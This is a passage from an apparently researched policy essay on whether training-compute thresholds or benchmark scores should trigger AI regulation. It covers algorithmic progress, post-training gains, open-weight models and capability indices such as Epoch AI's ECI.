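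Hooker's last objection is to using a fixed number at all. Neither the US order nor the AI Act gives a reason for choosing its figure over a higher or lower one. Fixed limits work for blood alcohol or birth weight because the distribution hardly changes from year to year. For AI, Hooker would instead test the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked on an index that combines compute with benchmarks for the risks that worry policymakers. The cutoff would move as models change, much as the EU's poverty line, set at 60% of median income, moves with incomes.

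In reply, Heim and Koessler say that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. Both the US order and the AI Act use them mainly to start oversight and testing, and both provide for officials to update the numbers. A threshold could also move automatically without any benchmarks, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

Hooker's ranking would lack some of the advantages of a compute trigger. A developer couldn't know before training whether its model would rank in the top 10%, and the regulator would need comparable scores for many models. The ranking would also select the same share of models every year, however many were dangerous.

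Heim and Koessler also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would leave time to adjust. Whether that happens depends largely on how fast training methods improve.

### Algorithmic progress

Researchers call the fall in the compute needed for a given ability algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in 2026, quotes an older Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If an ability takes C₀ FLOP today, then after t months it takes

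C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 5 × 10²⁵ after eight months, 2.5 × 10²⁵ after sixteen and 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years. By then, a model with this ability could be trained with far less compute than a 10²⁶ threshold and only slightly more than a 10²⁵ one.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues model capability as k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. They estimated k separately within three Llama generations, because models of the same generation share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

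This figure is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of about 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. Across the three generations, plausible values range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Epoch AI's 2026 article, an opinion piece by the lead researcher of that study, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Bengio and colleagues cite a lower range of 2 to 6 times from a 2024 study. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is based on the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability.

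| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | FLOP needed two years after an ability took 10²⁶ | Time until it takes less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 2.8× (older Epoch AI estimate) | 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 1 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |
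| 60× (MIRI) | 2 months | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

A regulator that reviewed its threshold every two years might just keep up with the older rate. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the compute needed for a given ability would fall from the US order's threshold to the AI Act's in a single year, which is fast by the standards of legislation.

None of these rates is reliable. Researchers know the training compute of only some models and have little public data on post-training. Developers also train their models to do well on benchmarks, which can make progress look faster than it is.

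The rate may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to changes that help more as compute grows. In one comparison, described by Epoch AI, the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues, developers of small models benefit less than the average suggests, and dangerous abilities spread to them more slowly. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the AI Act's threshold.

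Other evidence suggests the opposite. Better data and distillation help small models a great deal, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. A compute threshold would miss dangerous models in that range.

### Misses and false alarms at a fixed line

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for the same capability. Suppose the most efficient developer can produce a dangerous ability with 10²⁵ FLOP and the least efficient needs 6 × 10²⁶. A testing threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss the efficient developer's model, but would catch a model that the inefficient developer trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even though it lacks the ability.

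If the compute threshold stays fixed, both errors can grow. Better methods let efficient developers reach the dangerous ability with less compute, so a growing number of dangerous models fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and budgets grow, so developers with mediocre methods or harmless specialised products start to cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that the number of models above any fixed threshold will rise by a larger amount each year.

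Compute thresholds can become outdated quickly. The US order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was meant for models beyond the frontier at the time, and in July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above it. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought the largest training runs had probably passed it, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

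*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators will have to lower the threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. Keeping pace would be difficult, because if training methods became ten times more efficient each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³ within two years. That is less than a third of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and few people would call GPT-3 dangerous. Eventually, according to the paper, a single consumer graphics chip might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governing AI through compute would no longer work.

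According to Heim and Koessler, the threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve. If defences against cyberattacks improve as quickly as the models do, for instance, the same ability causes less harm and the threshold could stay where it is.

Regulators could also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a new method gets the same results with a fifth of the compute, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with that method counts as 10²⁶. This would correct for DeepSeek-V3's efficiency, but it can't be calculated before training because it depends on the model's measured performance. Researchers also disagree about which performance measure to use and when to apply it, and publishing the result could reveal a company's technical lead. For these reasons Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, though they think companies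 can use it internally.

### Why no FLOP figure marks the start of a danger

Even a threshold adjusted for algorithmic progress would need a starting value, and emergence makes that hard to choose. The compute at which abilities appeared in the 2022 survey varied by a factor of about a hundred. There is no reason to expect the abilities to hack, work on weapons and escape human control to all appear at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

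Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, so they don't provide the missing figure. Hooker also notes that many are fitted to fewer than a hundred models. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been erratic. To set a meaningful threshold for the ability to help make a biological weapon, someone would have to know, before any model had that ability, whether it improves predictably with compute.

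Once a model has the ability, we know that its training compute was enough for that developer using that method, but not that it was the minimum. A more efficient developer might have succeeded with far less, and an earlier model might have had the ability without anyone eliciting it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that extra run-time compute could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it.

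A compute threshold makes more sense as a marker of the limit of what people have tested. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to include, because these may have dangerous abilities nobody has seen. But once a large model has proved dangerous, smaller and cheaper models will soon have the same abilities, and a threshold set at the frontier will miss them.

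## How capability grows without a larger training run

Smaller models can catch up with larger ones partly because pre-training is only one source of ability. Developers can also improve a model by training it further, having it learn from a stronger model, giving it more time to work on a task, or connecting it to tools. Most of these methods need little compute compared with pre-training, so they count little or not at all toward a compute threshold.

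In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. The compute figures include reinforcement learning, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

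### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for comparing these methods. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with C FLOP reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need C′ FLOP to reach that score. The gain is then

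G = C′ / C

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is at half the AI Act's threshold. An enhancement with a gain of 5 makes it perform like a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. If the enhancement is a round of fine-tuning that uses 1% of the original compute, the developer's total rises only to 5.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Davidson and colleagues estimated gains and costs from published results. These are some of them:

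| Enhancement | Gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Run-time cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
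| Orca, fine-tuned on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Minerva, fine-tuned on scientific papers | about 5 in science, more than 67 in maths | 10% | unchanged |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | more than 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80× |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human instructions and preferences | more than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | unchanged |

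Most of the gains in the review were above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The models are old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

These estimates are also rough. The researchers ran no new experiments, and the papers they used may have picked benchmarks that favoured the new method. Each gain applies only to the task measured. Giving a model a calculator helps it with arithmetic, for example, whereas more pre-training helps it with almost everything. A very large gain can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on that task. For Minerva with repeated attempts, the formula gives a gain of 1.2 million on one maths benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their estimates look implausibly high.

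### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters in the same way as pre-training, and its results depend heavily on the quality of the data. Minerva's developers fine-tuned it on scientific papers, keeping the mathematical notation that ordinary data cleaning often removes. Their model with 8 billion parameters then beat the original PaLM, which has 540 billion, on the hardest maths benchmarks.

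*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) argues that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general abilities and mostly sharpens existing ones. Fine-tuning is still a concern for regulators, because a dangerous ability can be narrow. A model that becomes much better at one kind of laboratory work may be dangerous even if its average score across many subjects stays the same.

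### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In reasoning training, a model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions and coding tasks. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. The model also learns to reason for longer before answering, so part of the improvement comes from extra run-time compute.

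In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. The reasoning training likely used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard competition maths. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

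Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning at around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Comparing versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, it attributes roughly equal parts of the gain to the training and to the longer reasoning, which would be about threefold each. The gain depends on the task. Reasoning models did much better than ordinary models at maths but hardly any better at working out where a photo was taken, and on about a tenth of the benchmarks they showed no improvement.

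Pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the AI Act was drafted. Estimates of how much compute early reasoning models used for reasoning training vary widely. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, puts the amount below 0.01% of pre-training compute for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Both models had also learned from the outputs of other reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1, which was built on DeepSeek-V3, the estimate is about 20%, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

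*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives a much lower figure for R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours on H800s, or 3.75% of the hours spent on pre-training. Epoch AI's later article applies the one-fifth estimate to R1-Zero as well, but to perform that estimate's 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 100,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to average about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, well above its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The lower figure is therefore more credible for R1-Zero. The model's score on a maths competition rose from 10% to 71% during this training.

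In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. It expected reasoning training to reach the scale of the largest training runs by about 2026, after which its growth would slow to around fourfold a year.

Growth in the compute used for reasoning training seems to have slowed. R1-Zero's chip-hours correspond to about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If reasoning runs had grown tenfold every five months from that level in January 2025, they would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by April 2026. That is more compute than most of the 2026 Claude models used for all their training.

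It is less clear whether reasoning training now takes up most of the compute, because the leading companies rarely publish the split. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of two models, which raised its score on a coding benchmark from 58.4 to 72.6. Epoch AI puts the cost of DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at about $6 million. At that rate, $2.6 million would buy about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of the AI Act's threshold.

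The effect of reinforcement learning is easier to see when pre-training stays the same. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's figures for pre-training loss, a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. The scores come from different test set-ups, so small differences mean little, but the set-ups alone are less likely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

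Models are still improving through pre-training as well as post-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pre-training alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. A compute threshold that ignored post-training would create the same incentive.

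### Learning from other models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". It can train on the teacher's written answers or on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, which carry more information. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it roughly matched ChatGPT, which took about ten times as much compute to train.

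Distillation needs a teacher model that is already better than the student, so it mainly spreads abilities that exist elsewhere. But the public may never see the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a large model above the threshold, keeps it in-house and sells only a distilled version that falls below it. This would evade the threshold only if the regulator failed to check for unreleased models.

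The compute behind a distilled model includes training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce examples. According to Epoch AI, current policies typically count only the student's training. The AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Neither the Act nor the revoked US order clearly covers the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, although training and running them can take a lot of compute.

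Developers can also build on an older model. In "kickstarting", a new agent learns from an older one but is free to surpass it. One kickstarted agent needed only about a tenth of the training steps to match an agent trained from scratch. "Reincarnation", which reuses earlier agents in a similar way, cut the compute needed to match the previous agent by a factor of 10 to 15 and the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of 2 to 5.

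Model expansion copies the parameters of a trained model into part of a larger one, then trains the larger model. Because the copied part is already trained, the rest learns faster. Pistillo and Villalobos cite savings of 20% to 76%, but many of the experiments used small models such as BERT and GPT-2. Savings on a frontier model could be quite different.

### More run-time compute

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, distinguish two ways to spend run-time compute. A model can work sequentially, following one line of reasoning for longer, or in parallel, making many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

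1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise the successful one. An intruder can see at once whether an attack on a computer has worked, while checking a biological design may take weeks in a laboratory. More attempts should therefore raise the risk of cyberattacks sooner than that of biological weapons.

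Letting a model make many parallel attempts at a problem can replace a lot of training. Davidson and colleagues describe two versions of AlphaCode, a model for programming contests. The version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem outperformed the one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts, even though the larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train.

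Pistillo and Villalobos generalise from results like this. For most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual run-time compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and going beyond that helps little. In maths and coding the trade-off continues for longer, with 100,000 to a million times more run-time compute reducing the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. But accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last.

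Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, notes that with some methods, extra run-time compute helps only up to the largest amount the model used on a single task during training. Testers of these models could stop at that amount. Some newer models keep improving well beyond it, and Tillman thinks this makes dangerous-capability evaluations much harder.

### Tools and agents

A tool can supply knowledge or skills that a model lacks. Toolformer's developers trained their 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator or search engine partway through an answer. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute.

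Agent scaffolds organise a model's work on longer tasks. The LATS scaffold has the model propose five next steps, reflect on each, pursue the promising ones and backtrack when a path fails. It searches up to eight steps deep and calls the model twice for each option, which takes about 80 times the compute of a single answer. In other scaffolds, a model divides a job among copies of itself, which keep notes and learn from failed attempts. Anthropic's Claude Code similarly gives an ordinary Claude model the tools and access it needs to work on software.

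Pre-training a frontier model is very expensive. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Building a scaffold takes programming skill and access to a model, so many more people can do it, even long after the developer has finished testing. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", which would start protective measures below the level of ability known to be dangerous. The right size for the buffer is hard to determine because they lacked the data to calculate the gain from two of the three kinds of scaffold they examined.

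### Can the compute count be repaired?

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a correction for each of four ways to stay under a compute threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would work as follows:

| Way to stay under the threshold | Proposed correction |
|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Distillation and other reuse of models | Lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP for such models, or cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold |
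| Model expansion | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or to 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious |
| Extra run-time compute | Convert it into training compute and add it to the total |

The 15% rule was proposed for the US order, which did not say whether fine-tuning counted. The threshold comes from a scaling law in which 14.4% more training compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest change researchers can reliably detect. The rule would exempt the thousands of people who make small adjustments to published models. But compute is the wrong measure for reasoning training, which can greatly improve a model's answers with a small fraction of its pre-training compute. The reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1-Zero probably used less than 15% of the pre-training compute, so the rule would not have covered it.

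Counting all post-training, as the AI Act broadly does, closes that gap but adds little to the total. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 10% for reasoning training. The count rises to 5.5 × 10²⁴, still far below the threshold. If the reasoning training gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the model performs on reasoning tasks like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A full count will become more useful if reasoning training grows to rival pre-training in size, but even when the two are equal, the total is only twice the pre-training compute.

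It is also unclear which compute a full count should include. A developer may run many smaller experiments to find training problems and grading methods that work, and Epoch AI notes that these experiments could use far more compute than the main reasoning run. Counting them would include more of the work that made the model capable, but it would also penalise developers whose experiments failed.

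A regulator could instead give post-training more weight:

adjusted compute = pre-training + w × post-training

If reasoning training adds 10% to the compute and alone brings a threefold gain, the weight w has to be 20. If reasoning training does not help with a task, w should be zero for that task. Fine-tuning that only changes a model's tone should also get a weight of zero, even if it uses as much compute. So w depends on both the method and the task, and a regulator can find it only by testing the finished model, in which case it might as well use the test score.

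Adding a run-time term is harder still. In an example based on one by Pistillo and Villalobos, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. If its developer raises that to 10¹⁴, the thousandfold increase is worth a factor of about 100 in training compute. The model then counts as 10²⁶ FLOP and crosses the AI Act's threshold. (Their own version raises the figure to 10¹⁵ but still treats the increase as a thousandfold.)

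This assumes that the developer decides how much run-time compute the model uses. A developer sets a default and perhaps a maximum, but a customer can send the same request a thousand times or build a scaffold that does so, and someone who has downloaded the model can ignore the limits. Nobody knows at release how much compute the heaviest user will use, and falling chip prices will make larger amounts affordable later. The same model could count as 10²⁴ FLOP for a student with a free account and 10²⁶ for a criminal group with a large budget.

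If the regulator assumed the heaviest plausible use for every model, most of the models it flagged would be false alarms. Assuming that a thousandfold increase is always possible effectively lowers the 10²⁵ threshold to 10²³. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above that level at the end of 2024, and the number would be higher now. They also suggest that the problem may be smaller than it looks, because a developer that relies on extra run-time compute pays for it with every request. That cost would discourage a company from serving millions of people this way, but it would not discourage an attacker who needs the model to succeed only once.

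Lawmakers have not tried to solve this. Ansari examined the EU and US thresholds and a non-binding British code, and none of them attaches a duty to run-time compute. The survey does not cover newer American state laws or South Korean law. Because it is limited to thresholds, it also omits the EU code of practice's option for companies to define their own evaluation points by run-time compute.

Ansari considers 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people use a model, instead of revising the compute count. Fifteen already exist commercially in some form, although not always at the standard a regulator would need. This approach moves part of the responsibility from the developer to the company that runs the model, which can see how much compute each customer uses. None of the 20 is adequate when the company running the model is itself a highly capable adversary, such as one backed by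 a state.

### Who tests a model that strangers can alter?

No company can see how people use a model on their own computers. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights (the trained parameters) on 4 November. By 3 December it ranked first among models with public weights on one independent index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Anyone with the hardware can now fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and run it for as long as they like.

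Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers by filtering material on cyberattacks out of its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Outsiders could fine-tune the model on the missing material and might recover some of the lost skill.

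Modifying a model would probably take only a small fraction of the compute used to train it, but EU guidelines generally treat whoever modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of that compute. A stricter rule would be hard to enforce. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Most of their makers could not afford serious dangerous-capability tests, and anyone planning an attack would not run them voluntarily.

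The duty therefore fits best with the original developer, which knows what it removed from the training data and can still decide not to publish the weights. Moonshot released its model 12 days before publishing the weights. Testing only the filtered model would understate the risk, so a developer in that position would itself have to fine-tune the model on the removed material, switch off its safeguards, and test it with good scaffolds and a realistic budget to learn what others could do with the weights.

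Even a careful developer can't anticipate every scaffold or training method that people will invent later, and it can't recall the weights once they are public. Companies that host altered versions for paying customers could test those versions, since they know what they are running and can take it down. Those tests wouldn't cover private copies. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes a model's built-in safeguards, and a hosting company's controls don't apply to someone who runs the model at home.

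Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that the best public-weight models trailed models with private weights by six to seven months in cyber ability. If that gap holds, tests of the best private models can warn regulators and give defenders about half a year to prepare before anyone can download and alter a model with similar abilities.

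## Benchmark scores as a trigger

The lag of six to seven months between public and private models is measured by test scores, regardless of how much pre-training, reinforcement learning or distillation went into each model. A benchmark trigger likewise depends only on the score, not on how the developer built the model.

### Where to draw the line

A law can set the threshold as a score on a test of one dangerous skill, such as troubleshooting virology experiments or breaking into a simulated network. This measures the danger most directly, but each danger needs its own test, and somebody has to decide which score is worrying. A law can instead use a score on an index of general ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many ordinary benchmarks. It can also set the threshold relative to the best current models, so that the threshold rises as models improve.

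*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) takes the relative approach. It proposes that outside auditors examine frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models and systems at most a year behind the best on a wide range of general benchmarks. It compares this with the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, based on either ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

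Suppose the best model in wide use a year ago scores 150 on some index, and today's best scores 165. A new model that scores 155 counts as frontier because it exceeds 150. A year from now the threshold will be 165, so an identical new model will be exempt, although it could do just as much harm. That exemption makes sense only if defences have improved in the meantime, or if regulators can learn enough about the new model from tests of older ones.

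The number of systems a relative threshold covers also depends on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues note that if general scores stopped rising quickly, very few systems would be in scope. In late 2025, a one-year band would have covered all the leading developers. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, while the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress.

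### How an index combines many tests

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI draws on 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, and a plain average would favour a model tested only on the easy ones. The index therefore estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model at the same time. If one model has been tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B make it possible to compare all three benchmarks.

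Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

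Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI distinguishes well between models near its own difficulty but poorly between much stronger ones. By the same formula, a model at 165 would score about 98.4% and one at 175 about 99.8%.

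A single scale is reasonable because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means two tests rank the models identically. The median was 0.68 even for pairs in different subjects.

A general index could understate the danger of a model with uneven abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, weaker pattern in which models are good at working as agents but bad at vision and perhaps maths, and breaking into a network takes agent skills. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. The separate cyber index in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* would suit a law about cyberattacks better, because it adds cybersecurity benchmarks that the general index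 lacks.

An index built for research also needs changes before a law can use it to trigger legal duties. Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%, so a model with few results, or one that scores above 90% on nearly every test, gets no score. Scores have a margin of error, and a regulator would have to decide whether an estimate of 149, with a plausible range of 146 to 152, meets a threshold of 150. Epoch AI may also revisit the two anchor values, so a law that set a threshold score would have to specify a version of the index too.

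### What benchmarks catch that compute misses

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, announced a collection of studies on applying the AI Act to general-purpose models. Outside experts wrote the studies, which do not represent the Commission's position.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out a benchmark trigger in detail. They ran 33 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of a maths benchmark called MATH, and HumanEval, which consists of short programming tasks. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum which best captures how the models differ. With each test score written as a fraction, the result was:

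score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

This sum accounted for 69% of the variation between models. After the researchers adjusted for the spread of scores on each test, the four tests had almost equal weight, so a simple average would have given a similar ranking. Dropping any one test changed the ranking only slightly. They set the threshold at GPT-4o's score of 0.99, only as an example.

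| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH, level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | yes |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | sets the line |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 | no |

The benchmark trigger covers DeepSeek-V3 and misses Llama 3.1 405B because it accounts for DeepSeek's more efficient training. A 10²⁵ FLOP threshold does the reverse. OpenAI's o3-mini, which is smaller and cheaper than the company's flagships, ranked first among the 33 models. The best argument for benchmarks is that scores reflect a model's ability however its developer saved compute.

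The last row shows how misleading a score can be. DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with reasoning training, so it should have scored higher than V3, but it ranked third from the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Its 7.1% on GPQA Diamond is far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A careful reader would notice that something was wrong, but a law that applied the formula mechanically would have exempted the model. Hobbhahn and colleagues knew about the problem and present the table only as a demonstration.

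They also suggest limiting the cost by testing in stages. Every developer would run MMLU-Pro, and a model that scored below 65% would need no further tests. The others would take GPQA Diamond and MATH, and only those that did well would go on to more expensive tests of software and machine-learning work. As a rule of thumb, a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. Staged testing is cheap enough to apply to many models, but the faulty DeepSeek-R1 run would have exempted that model from further tests at the first stage.

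*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another study in the collection, also uses capabilities, in this case to determine which models are general-purpose. According to a conference abstract, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, the method assesses ability in four areas, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and combines the results into one measure of generality. A specialised biological model could fail such a test and still be dangerous, so a lack of generality is a poor reason to exempt a model from testing.

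### Safety benchmarks

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a trigger that a model could meet by having both high general ability and harmful tendencies. Safety benchmarks, which check whether a model produces dangerous output, would identify those tendencies. All general-purpose models would take an inexpensive ability test and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded the ability threshold would take more demanding tests for particular risks, as would any model meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis.

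Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks quite mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. A survey he cites lists 144 safety evaluations, many of them very narrow. Some also use questions written by language models, which can be unreliable.

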